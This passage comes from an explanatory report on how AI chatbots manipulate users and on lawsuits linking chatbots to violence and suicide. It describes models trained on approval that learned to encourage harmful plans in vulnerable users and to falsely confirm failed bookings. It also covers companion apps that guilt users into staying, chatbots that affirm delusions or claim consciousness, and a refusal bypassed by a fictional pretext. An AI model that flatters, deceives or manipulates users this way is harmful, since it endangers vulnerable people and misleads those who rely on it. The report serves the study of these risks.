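A manipulator might combine advice with delegation. For example, a chatbot could first tell a user that everyone rounds up their expenses, then offer to fill in the form so that the user never has to write a false number. None of these experiments tested that combination.

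### Changing what people consider wrong

An AI might also change a person's moral standards, so that an act they once condemned seems less bad. Two studies from 2026 found that conversations with a chatbot can change moral judgements, and that some of the change lasts at least two weeks.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people in Hong Kong rate how immoral eight acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. The acts were fairly mild, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed poorly. After each rating, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes. In four conversations, the chatbot secretly argued for a more lenient view if the rating was above 5 and a stricter view if it was below. In the other four, it chatted about neutral subjects such as cats and dogs.

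When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and it was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Ratings in the neutral condition barely moved. Participants' views on how much punishment the acts deserved changed much less consistently.

The design makes these shifts hard to interpret. Someone who gives an unusually high rating one day tends to give a more ordinary one later, with or without a chatbot. Because the chatbot always argued toward the middle of the scale, this drift would look like persuasion. The neutral condition's average could hide the drift, since high ratings moving down would cancel out low ones moving up. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that they say exclude this explanation. But their overall comparison of the two conditions after two weeks was only just statistically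 significant, after they removed two outliers. The study is reasonable evidence of a short-term effect, but weak evidence for the researchers' suggestion that the effect may grow with time.

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave two versions of GPT-4o opposing moral outlooks. One argued that people must follow moral rules, such as a rule against harming anyone, while the other argued for whatever produces the best overall outcome. In the first experiment, 124 people discussed 20 dilemmas with one of the two, exchanging about 49 messages in total, and judged whether the act in each dilemma was appropriate.

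In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act did enough good that the two outlooks gave opposite answers. In the other ten, the benefit was too small, so both outlooks rejected the act. Comparing the two sets allows researchers to score each outlook separately:

U = (share of acts rejected when the benefit is small) − (share rejected when it is large)

D = (share rejected when the benefit is large) / (1 − U)

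U measures concern for outcomes, and D measures attachment to rules. For example, someone who rejects nine of the ten acts with small benefits and six of the ten with large benefits has a U of 0.3 and a D of about 0.86. Asking only about the dilemmas with large benefits would not distinguish a person who cares about outcomes from one who doesn't mind harming people.

Each version moved people toward its own outlook. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in attachment to rules and by 0.98 in concern for outcomes. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. But participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so they may partly have remembered their earlier answers rather than adopted a new outlook.

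A second experiment tested whether the change carried over to other questions. About two thirds of the 274 American participants discussed the dilemmas with one of the chatbots, while a control group judged them alone. All then considered 11 new policies, including compulsory vaccination and legal euthanasia. The increase in attachment to rules predicted a lower intention to vote for all 11. Lyu and colleagues think this is because people who focus on rules see an active change as morally riskier than leaving things as they are. The increase in concern for outcomes predicted no consistent change in voting intention. These estimates depend on a statistical model of how moral outlook affects policy views, so they are less certain than the change in outlook.

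The outcome-focused chatbot made people more willing to accept harming one person to help others, a justification some violent offenders also give for what they do. But the dilemmas were hypothetical, with guaranteed outcomes, and neither study measured behaviour. Behaviour may not follow, since in the petition experiments the conversations that changed the most attitudes did not produce the most signatures.

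### From small lies to serious crime

The experiments tested acts that are much easier than a violent crime. Signing a petition is legal, takes a minute and makes most people feel good about themselves. Lying about a die roll could gain a participant at most £2.50, with no punishment and no obvious victim. Someone considering an armed robbery has to plan it, risk prison and be prepared to hurt someone. They also have to remain willing for hours or days after the conversation, while participants in the experiments could act almost immediately.

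These obstacles seem to have mattered in the experiments. The petition chatbot had much less effect when helping the cause took effort. Most people who read advice to lie still didn't claim a false six, and most human assistants gave up money rather than follow an instruction to cheat as much as possible. If many people resist a dishonest act worth a few cents, they should resist violence far more strongly.

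The closest thing to a direct test used a human persuader. After the Watergate scandal in the 1970s, psychologists in the United States had a man pose as a private investigator and invite students to join a burglary for a government agency, which was never carried out. Nearly half agreed when he promised them immunity from prosecution, but only about one in twenty agreed when he did not. Evidently, ordinary people can agree to a crime when someone presents it as official and safe. A chatbot cannot grant immunity, but it could falsely assure a person that the police will never find out. The study measured only whether students agreed to take part, and some would surely have backed out before committing the burglary.

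The results extend most safely to offences that resemble the experiments, such as padding an expense claim or under-declaring income. These offences take little planning, involve no confrontation with a victim, and are easy for the person to excuse. If AI advice makes even a few more people in a hundred willing to cheat this way, the total cost could be large.

The mobilisation result suggests that the more likely targets for manipulation toward serious crime are people already inclined to act, though this is an inference because the experiments involved lawful causes. A chatbot would have great difficulty turning a contented person into an attacker in one conversation. But someone who already hates a colleague and has imagined hurting them doesn't need new beliefs, and might need only a justification or help deciding when and where to act. Helping people plan when and where to act was one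 of the most effective strategies in the petition study, and advice that supplied a justification increased lying about the die.

The comparison could fail because different things hold the two groups back. People who support a petition but haven't signed it are mostly busy, or nobody has asked them. A person with violent fantasies may be held back by conscience, fear of prison or love for their family, and a reminder doesn't weaken those restraints. A chatbot would have to weaken them or reach the person when they are already weak, for example during a delusion that makes the person believe they are acting in self-defence. Researchers can't create that situation in a laboratory, so the only direct evidence comes from real criminal cases, where nobody can observe what the person would have done without the chatbot.

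## Why would a chatbot manipulate someone without being told to?

Most chatbots in persuasion experiments had instructions to change someone's mind. A chatbot can also learn manipulative habits without such instructions when developers train it to win people's approval.

### How approval becomes manipulation

Training on approval repeats a short cycle:

1. The model replies to many users.
2. Users or paid raters mark the replies as good or bad, for example with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down.
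3. The developer adjusts the model to produce more replies like the ones people liked and fewer like the ones they disliked.
4. The adjusted model talks to more users, and the cycle starts again.

Nothing in this cycle checks whether a reply was true or good for the user. Someone worried about a strange mole may give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that calls the mole harmless, and they won't come back months later to change the rating. If enough people do this, the model becomes more likely to give false reassurance, although nobody wanted it to.

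Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this in simulation. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small open model that already behaved well in nearly all of their test conversations. Other language models played the users and rated the replies.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In therapy-style chats, the model learned to encourage simulated users who wanted to take drugs or steal, because they rewarded encouragement. In another setting, the model's booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Users gave bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to claim the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether they really wanted to travel.

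The researchers had designed these users to reward bad behaviour, so it is not very surprising that the model learned it. A further experiment is more worrying. Most of the simulated users in the therapy-style chats now rewarded sound advice, and only a minority, who seemed gullible or dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement. Even when this minority was just 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while advising everyone else properly.

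Some invented numbers show why. Suppose sound advice gets a thumbs-up from 80% of ordinary users and 20% of vulnerable ones, while encouragement gets one from 10% and 90%. If 2% of users are vulnerable, the average approval is:

- sound advice for everyone: 0.98 × 0.80 + 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.788
- encouragement for everyone: 0.98 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.116
- sound advice for ordinary users, encouragement for vulnerable ones: 0.98 × 0.80 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.802

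If a model can tell the two groups apart, it always scores highest by treating them differently, however small the minority is. A model usually knows nothing about the paid raters who will judge it, so it can learn only the kinds of flattery that work on raters in general.

The harmful behaviour was also hard to detect, because the trained models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Adding safety examples, even when they made up three quarters of the training data, improved those scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. When Williams and colleagues used a second model to remove bad conversations from the training data, the booking chatbot stopped inventing confirmations but learned to talk people out of their trips.

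This early result came from small models, simulated users and conversations of one or two exchanges, but evidence from real users has since supported part of it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o extremely flattering, and said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed. Experiments have also confirmed that real people rate flattering replies more highly. This evidence concerns flattery of users in general, and doesn't establish that any commercial model has learned to single out vulnerable people.

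### Flattery and everyday conflict

Sycophancy is the best-tested way that AI can lead to everyday conflict. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) began by measuring how often 11 leading models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On ordinary requests for advice, humans endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. The models did so 48% more often, which appears to mean 48 percentage points.

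The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are to blame in a dispute. The forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The models were also given 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a former supervisor's signature, and endorsed 47% of those on which they took a clear side. The typical model took a side on only about 1,400 statements, so it endorsed roughly a tenth of the total.

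Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested how this agreement affects people. In the first two, participants imagined being at fault in a dispute and read a reply that supported or criticised them. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI for eight rounds. The table shows the difference between people who got an agreeable AI and those who got a critical one, on a scale from 1 to 7.

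| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who got a critical reply from the AI, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got an agreeable one. This may be partly because the agreeable replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Neither a warm tone nor telling people that an AI had written the reply made a detectable difference to these judgements.

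These experiments had no neutral group because Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval. They compared agreement with outright disapproval instead, so some of the difference between the groups must come from criticism making people doubt themselves. The results can't show how much worse an agreeable chatbot is than no chatbot. In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The study also measured intentions, and a person who feels unapologetic after a chat may still apologise the next day.

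Even so, the effect in the live chats is large for one short conversation about a real relationship. If both people in a quarrel consult an agreeable chatbot, each could end up more certain that the other should apologise.

The participants rated the agreeable AI's replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Developers who train on those ratings will get more flattery, and they may lose users if they remove it.

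### What companion chatbots do when users say goodbye

Companies that sell companion chatbots earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, so they benefit when users stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found that users said goodbye in 12% to 23% of conversations on three chatbots, and in more than half of the very long ones.

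The researchers had GPT-4o pose as a user of six popular companion apps. In each of 200 conversations per app, it chatted for four exchanges and then said goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37% of the replies to the goodbye were emotionally manipulative, with rates from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included pleading, hinting at something the user would miss, and role-playing physical restraint. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, never used any of these tactics, so they are evidently not necessary for a companion chatbot.

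The researchers then tested five of the tactics on 1,161 American adults, who talked to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and said goodbye. Another 1,137 people read the same replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 3.60 | 43 |
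| Acts out grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 48 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 0.93 | 70 |

Every tactic kept people talking. The paper's headline figure, a rise in messages of up to 14 times, is so large because people who got a neutral goodbye wrote almost nothing. The most effective tactic kept people in the chat for 98 seconds instead of 16. In a sample of those who wrote back, three quarters repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely, as they might with a person.

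People stayed because they were curious or angry, not because of any detectable enjoyment. Guilt had no detectable effect either, but 15 minutes is little time to become attached to a chatbot. Pleading might work much better on someone who has talked to the same companion every night for months.

Pleading and restraint can also hurt the company, because they made people much more willing to quit the app and warn others about it. On a 100-point scale of whether the company deserved to be sued, restraint scored 37 and a neutral goodbye 17. But the hint that the user would miss something, the most effective tactic by far, didn't significantly raise any of these measures, even though people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral reply. Customer anger may therefore push companies to drop pleading and restraint but keep the most effective tactic.

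### How agreement reinforces a delusion

Flattery that makes one person stubborn in a quarrel can do far more harm to someone who is losing touch with reality, because each agreeable reply can seem to confirm their delusions.

Careful reasoning does not reliably protect the user. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a mathematical model of a user who updates their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, and found that a sycophantic chatbot can still draw this user into a delusion. A simpler calculation gives the basic idea. Each time the chatbot agrees, the user should update the odds that the belief is true:

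new odds = old odds × (chance of agreement if true / chance of agreement if false)

Suppose a user gives a strange idea a 10% chance of being true (odds of 1 to 9) and assumes the chatbot is twice as likely to agree with a true idea as with a false one. After five separate agreements, the user's odds rise to 32 to 9, or about 78%. But if the chatbot agrees with everything, its agreement is not evidence, and the user should still be at 10%. The user's only mistake was the assumption about the chatbot. Making the chatbot stick to true statements would not fully solve this, because it could still mention only the facts that fit the idea.

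*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who, by their own or their families' accounts, had suffered psychological harm. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and 37.5% attributed great importance to the user or their ideas. In one message, a chatbot told a user that their idea was the kind of thing that becomes worth billions.

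The chatbots also claimed or implied that they were conscious in 21% of their messages. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*, a 2026 analysis of 185 reports from users and people close to them, found that belief in the AI's consciousness was the most common theme among users' delusions, at 46%.

In the logs, conversations went on for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, whether from the user or the chatbot. Such messages may keep people talking, or they may be more common among people who were going to talk for hours anyway. The chatbots were also agreeable when users expressed violent thoughts. They discouraged violence after only about 17% of 82 such messages. Moore and colleagues give two figures for how often the chatbots encouraged it, 17% in one place and a third in another.

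A long conversation makes a safe reply less likely. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) later replayed parts of these conversations to newer models. With 350 earlier messages added, a model failed to discourage self-harm 41% of the time, up from 30% without them. A chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, so one that has spent hours playing a devoted partner or a fellow discoverer is likely to keep doing so.

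### How common are these conversations?

In 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's 800 million users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. As *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) points out, the estimate cannot separate delusions linked to AI from other psychosis. Many of these people would have been ill even without a chatbot.

Medical records give a much lower number. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients treated between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 cases of psychosis linked to chatbot use, or 0.013%. In 64% of those cases, the chatbot made existing symptoms worse, and it rarely set off new ones. Most of the patients (61%) were in their first episode of psychosis,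 when people often search for an explanation of what is happening to them.

The hospital's figure is probably too low, because it misses people who never sought treatment and those whose clinicians didn't ask about chatbots. Of the 28 cases, 24 came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. That fits the model's reputation for flattery, but chatbot use and doctors' awareness of the problem grew over the same period. The two estimates suggest that chatbot-linked psychosis is rare, and that the chatbot more often worsens an illness than causes one. Because chatbots have hundreds of millions of users, even a rare effect can harm many people.

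### Have newer models improved?

OpenAI's models have improved considerably. In October 2025, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* that it had worked with mental health experts to train ChatGPT to recognise distress and calm conversations down. It had also begun routing sensitive chats to safer models and suggesting breaks during long sessions.

According to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*, the updated GPT-5 followed OpenAI's guidelines in 92% of test cases involving psychosis, mania and similar symptoms, up from 27%. For emotional reliance, the score rose from 50% to 97%. These are OpenAI's own automated tests. According to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the company built them around cases its earlier models handled badly, so the low starting scores do not represent ordinary conversations.

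*DelusionEval* is an outside check, though OpenAI and Google helped fund it. Moore and colleagues gave each model 589 excerpts of real conversations from 18 harmed users and had another model judge the replies. GPT-4o gave delusional replies, such as endorsing a false belief or claiming to be conscious, 50.3% of the time, compared with 15.6% for GPT-5.4, from 2026. GPT-5.4 also discouraged self-harm or violence in 63% of the relevant replies, compared with 25% in the original conversations.

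But progress was uneven. GPT-4o did worse than its predecessor GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 32.3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave delusional replies 64% of the time, and one version of Grok 4.20, a 2026 model from xAI, did so about 70% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 expressed affection or a bond with the user about twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

Newer models have since replaced several of these. The researchers also deliberately chose stretches where the original chatbot had behaved badly, so the percentages are a poor guide to ordinary use. But the replay left out features such as memory of past chats, which could make real conversations worse. OpenAI has also worked on long conversations. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) described updates that look for signs of risk building up over time.

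### Does manipulation require intent?

Lachman (2026), in *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?*, calls chatbots' appeals to guilt and fear of missing out deliberate. De Freitas and colleagues are more careful and say they don't know whether the farewell tactics came from training or from developers' instructions, or whether the designers were even aware of them. Some of the apps also host characters that users created, so a possessive boyfriend character may be another user's creation.

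When Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it usually justified encouraging a harmful plan as being for the user's own good, and was often willing to deceive the user for that purpose. In a person, this would be good evidence of intent, but a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it produced its answer. Williams and colleagues think training had distorted this model's reasoning to justify whatever had earned high ratings.

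The argument for requiring intent is that people ordinarily understand manipulation as something one person does to another for a purpose. A misleading road sign, for example, doesn't manipulate anyone. A chatbot's flattering reply differs from the sign because the model produces it as a result of how similar replies affected people. Some orchids attract male wasps by resembling females. The orchid intends nothing, but it has that shape because the shape fools wasps, and biologists call this deception.

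El-Sayed and colleagues' three conditions do not mention intent either. A chatbot that tells an angry user they did nothing wrong, and leaves out the other person's side, can meet all three. The narrower term "deception" is harder to apply. The booking chatbot's invented confirmation was plainly false, but it was deceptive only if a model can act deliberately.

Intent matters more for deciding whom to blame. A developer who didn't foresee that training a chatbot on users' approval would make it flatter them has made a mistake, but one who has measured the flattery and keeps it because users stay longer has chosen to manipulate them, whatever the model intends.

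## What do cases of violence and suicide after chatbot conversations show?

In the best-documented cases of violence or suicide after conversations with a chatbot, no court has found that the chatbot caused the act. In one case, a judge accepted that a chatbot's words had helped stop an attack, although the same chatbot had earlier reassured the attacker about his plan.

The evidence varies a lot in quality. A court's findings are the most reliable, because both sides have had a chance to challenge the evidence behind them. Chat logs show exactly what the chatbot wrote, but the public usually sees only the excerpts that a user, journalist or lawyer chose. A complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, gives one side's account before anyone has tested it.

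### Jaswant Singh Chail

On Christmas morning 2021, a police officer found 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen. He pleaded guilty to three offences, including attempting to injure or alarm the sovereign. The judge heard six days of psychiatric evidence and gave his conclusions in *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023).

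Chail's plan was well advanced before he used the chatbot:

- **Early 2021:** he decided to kill the Queen, mainly to avenge the 1919 Amritsar massacre, in which troops under British command shot hundreds of unarmed people.
- **February to April:** he applied to the armed forces and the Ministry of Defence Police, in some cases to get closer to the royal family.
- **September:** he searched online for "Sandringham Christmas", after the estate where the Queen usually spent the holiday.
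- **9 November:** he bought the crossbow.
- **2 December:** he joined Replika, an app for creating artificial companions, and made one called Sarai.

Three days after joining, he told Sarai that he was an assassin. When he asked whether it thought he was mad or delusional, it said no. On 22 December he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and it reassured him that he could. But when he wrote on 11 December that he would probably die, it had answered that it wanted to prevent that and that his purpose was to live. On Christmas Eve it told him it would never let him die, yet agreed that they would be united in death.

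Two months later, Chail told police he had given himself up because he remembered being told that his purpose was to live. Hilliard accepted this explanation.

Two psychiatrists thought Chail had become psychotic, meaning that he had lost contact with reality. A third, Professor Blackwood, whom the prosecution had instructed, thought he had not. They disagreed less about the chatbot. Dr Brown, one of the two who thought Chail was psychotic, believed his loneliness and depression had made him particularly vulnerable to the chatbot's encouragement. Blackwood also thought its supportive replies may have strengthened Chail's intentions.

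Hilliard concluded that Chail was psychotic by Christmas, and perhaps as early as September, but that the idea of killing the Queen came before the illness. He also found that Chail delusionally believed he was communicating with an angel through the chatbot and would join it after death. Chail told Dr Brown that this reunion was quite a big motive. So Chail's plan did not come from the chatbot, but the chatbot may have given him another reason not to fear dying in the attempt.

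The sentence was nine years in custody, starting in a high-security psychiatric hospital, followed by five years of supervision. Replika's maker was not on trial, so nobody had to prove what its product had caused.

### Stein-Erik Soelberg and Suzanne Adams

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut, according to police statements reported by Fortune (2025).

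Soelberg had posted many of his conversations with ChatGPT online. In them, the chatbot told him that he was not insane and rated his risk of delusion as near zero. When he suspected from a bottle's packaging that he was being poisoned, it agreed that the packaging fitted an attempt to kill him. It also told him that a restaurant receipt contained symbols referring to his mother and a demon. These chats are strong evidence that ChatGPT affirmed his delusions of persecution and added details to them. The widely quoted excerpts don't show it suggesting that he hurt his mother.

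He had serious problems long before this. Police reports going back to 2018 describe heavy drinking, suicide threats and suicide attempts. Even his estate's complaint, quoted in The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, says that ChatGPT created a delusional world he "was more than ready to believe". The complaint also says that neither death would have happened without his relationship with the chatbot.

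Adams's estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in a California state court, and Soelberg's estate sued OpenAI in a federal court. The state case is mainly about whether ChatGPT contributed to Adams's killing, and the federal case is mainly about whether it contributed to Soelberg's suicide (Daily Journal, 2026). OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the federal case because it overlapped with the state case, but he refused in April 2026. His ruling allows both cases to continue but does not decide what caused either death.

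Seeborg's point that the chatbot could have caused one death without causing the other is still useful. Telling a man that his mother is spying on him could make him see her as an enemy, but it does not explain why he would kill himself. Soelberg, like Chail, also believed that he would meet his chatbot again in the afterlife, a belief that has more to do with the suicide than with the killing.

### Adam Raine

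Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents found his conversations with ChatGPT on his phone and sued OpenAI that August. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) described the case as the first of its kind against the company.

The parents allege that ChatGPT systematically isolated their son from the people who loved him. In one exchange quoted in the complaint, he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plan where his family would find it and stop him, and the chatbot urged him not to leave it. According to the complaint, it also discouraged him from confiding in his mother and gave him information about suicide methods, while repeatedly advising him to seek help.

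OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the teenager's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that, according to the company, the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and he told it that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it. OpenAI also argued that he found information elsewhere, got around safeguards by pretending to ask about a fictional character, and had said that people he reached out to ignored him.

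Both accounts draw on the same logs, and most of both could be true. Counting referrals isn't enough, because one reply while a boy is deciding whether to let his family find out may matter more than dozens of suggestions to call a helpline. But his parents' lawyers picked the quoted exchanges from months of conversation, so a neutral reader would need the full logs to see how often each kind of reply occurred and what he did after it.

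At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge grouped 13 lawsuits against OpenAI so that one court could handle their shared questions. The lawsuits include the Raine case and the one about Adams's killing, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the group had grown to 33 by December.

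### An alleged murder plot and a campus shooting

In November 2026 James Gates, from North Carolina, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had helped his wife plan to kill him. According to Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI*, the complaint says that she first used the chatbot for work and household questions, then to discuss her marriage. It allegedly fed her suspicion that he was spying on her and planned to leave her with nothing. She then allegedly asked about a poison, saying the questions were for self-protection. Screenshots in the complaint reportedly show that the chatbot answered and told her she was asking one of the questions "for exactly the right reason". Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* adds that ChatGPT allegedly wrote her a personalised plan.

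Gates went to the police after finding a handwritten note, which also contained a reminder to clear the conversations. Prosecutors charged his wife with attempted murder in 2025 but dropped the case in April 2026 for lack of evidence, so no court has found that there was a plot. OpenAI says it banned the user and gave information to the police.

A gunman killed two people and wounded several others at Florida State University in April 2025. Published logs of the accused gunman's chats show that he asked ChatGPT about weapons and timing, and that it answered a practical question shortly before the attack. The widow of one victim sued OpenAI in May 2026. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that she accuses the chatbot of encouraging the shooting. The most publicized logs are better evidence of practical help than of encouragement. In September the company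 asked the court to dismiss the suit, on the grounds that it had no way to foresee the attack and no legal obligation to alert anybody.

### What role did the chatbot play?

A chatbot might affirm a belief, encourage an act, isolate a person from others or give practical help. The table shows what kind of evidence there is for each role.

| Case | Affirmed a belief | Encouraged the act | Isolated the person | Gave practical help |
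|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chail | Court record | Court record, but it also discouraged him | None known | Slight, in his journal |
| Soelberg | Published chats | None known | Alleged | None known |
| Raine | Alleged | Alleged | Alleged, with quoted chats | Alleged, with quoted chats |
| Gates | Alleged | Alleged | None known | Alleged, with screenshots |
| Florida State | None known | Alleged | None known | Published chats |

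Encouraging an act is persuasion in the ordinary sense, but affirming a false belief can also be manipulation. Of the roles the chatbot may have played in the Soelberg chats, affirming false beliefs has the strongest evidence. A belief that someone is trying to kill you can lead to violence even if no one recommends violence.

Isolation works indirectly, by cutting a person off from people who might talk them out of acting. If the Raine complaint is accurate, isolating Adam Raine may have been the most harmful thing the chatbot did, because he was considering letting his family find out.

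A chatbot can give an attacker practical help without persuading them to attack. Someone who has already decided to attack might ask where to buy a weapon, and the answer may make the attack more likely to succeed. In October 2025, an 18-year-old in Wales killed his mother after manipulating DeepSeek's chatbot into answering questions about weapons. It had refused until he said he was writing a book about serial killers.

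But the same answer can both help and persuade. An answer that praises the user's reasons gives the user a justification as well as information, much as the advice to lie did in the die-rolling experiments. The alleged reply to Gates's wife would fit this pattern.

Apart from anything its chatbot says, a company may also fail to act on what it knows. In February 2026, a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Months earlier, OpenAI had banned the shooter's account because of messages about gun violence, and staff had debated whether to tell the police. The company decided the messages did not meet its threshold for doing so, and later changed its guidelines.

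### Would it have happened anyway?

The fact that a killer used a chatbot is almost no evidence that it influenced them. Suppose that 3 in 100,000 people commit a killing each year. ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users. If they are as violent as everyone else, the number of killers among them each year would be:

1,200,000,000 × 3 / 100,000 = 36,000

This would be true even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. Most of these killers would have used it within a week of the killing because they use it every week. About 9 in 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year, so the same calculation gives roughly 108,000 suicides a year among users.

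A log in which the killer discusses the killing is more informative, but some of these logs would exist by coincidence too. If one killer in ten planned ahead, and one in ten of those asked ChatGPT about the plan as they might have asked a search engine, there would be 360 such logs a year. These shares are invented, but even much smaller ones would mean more cases than have reached the news.

By the same arithmetic, if ChatGPT raised the rate of killing among its users by 1%, it would cause 360 additional deaths a year. Crime statistics would not reveal this increase, because the number of killings varies by more than 1% from year to year.

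The details of the logs are more useful than the number of cases. Timing can show whether a plan came before the conversations. Chail's plan came first by most of a year, so it did not originate with the chatbot. Raine's case is less clear. OpenAI says his suicidal thoughts were years old, but the attempts described in the complaint began in March 2025, about two months after the chatbot allegedly started giving him information about methods. That order fits his parents' account, though he had also left his basketball team, become more seriously ill and moved to online schooling, any of which could have made things worse.

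It also matters who raised an idea first. Soelberg told ChatGPT he suspected he was being poisoned, and it agreed, then introduced the idea that there were symbols on the receipt. Jonathan Gavalas, an American, died by suicide in October 2025. His father alleges that Google's chatbot Gemini drew him into an imaginary covert mission, which included an attempted attack near Miami's airport. If the full logs support this, Gemini supplied the plan itself.

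In one of the 33 San Francisco cases, the parents of 15-year-old Mathias Habib, from Lebanon, allege that ChatGPT introduced dark philosophical ideas unprompted before his suicide in April 2026. If true, this would be important evidence about where the ideas came from. His father also told journalists that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three sessions. This count is much weaker evidence because it doesn't show what the chatbot said about eudaimonia, which KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* notes can be translated as happiness or a life well lived.

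The best evidence of influence would be a change of plan soon after a particular reply. Chail's decision to stop is the clearest example, although the evidence for it is what he recalled to police while under investigation. His apparent change of destination is weaker evidence of the chatbot's influence, because public news is enough to explain it. He had searched for Sandringham in September but travelled to Windsor in December, and he wrote in his journal that Sarai had said his target would be at a castle. But Buckingham Palace had announced on 20 December that the Queen would spend Christmas at Windsor, and he booked his train ticket two days later.

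### Compared with what?

Much of the disagreement between families and companies arises because they compare what happened with different alternatives. OpenAI has pointed to Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts, which suggests that he would have been at risk without ChatGPT. That may well be right, but his parents can reply that the fair comparison is with a chatbot that urged him to tell his mother. Even a person already at high risk might have survived if the chatbot had responded better.

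An existing illness is therefore weaker evidence for the companies than it first appears. A chatbot's reply probably makes the most difference to people who are already ill or suicidal. The hospital study of psychosis linked to chatbots fits this, since in most cases the chatbot made existing symptoms worse. But vulnerability doesn't prove the families' case either, because vulnerable people are also the most likely to come to harm without a chatbot.

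To test whether chatbots contribute to violence and suicide, researchers could compare the chat logs of users who expressed suicidal or violent thoughts and later acted on them with those of similar users who expressed such thoughts but did not act. If the chatbot had affirmed users' plans much more often in the first group, that would be far better evidence than any single case. It still would not prove that the chatbot contributed, because chatbots tend to agree with users, so more determined users would probably get more affirmation. Companies could reduce this problem by comparing outcomes before and after they changed a model, since users did not choose the date of the change. Only the companies have the logs for such a study, and they would have to protect the privacy of people who never agreed to take part.

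### How public tallies choose their cases

News reports often add up the cases. In its headline, Tom's Guide's *Man sues OpenAI alleging ChatGPT helped his wife try to murder him* calls the Gates case the tenth homicide that people have accused ChatGPT of abetting in less than two years. But Gates survived, and prosecutors dropped the charge. The number is therefore a count of accusations, and it doesn't show how many people were killed or whether a chatbot caused any of the deaths.

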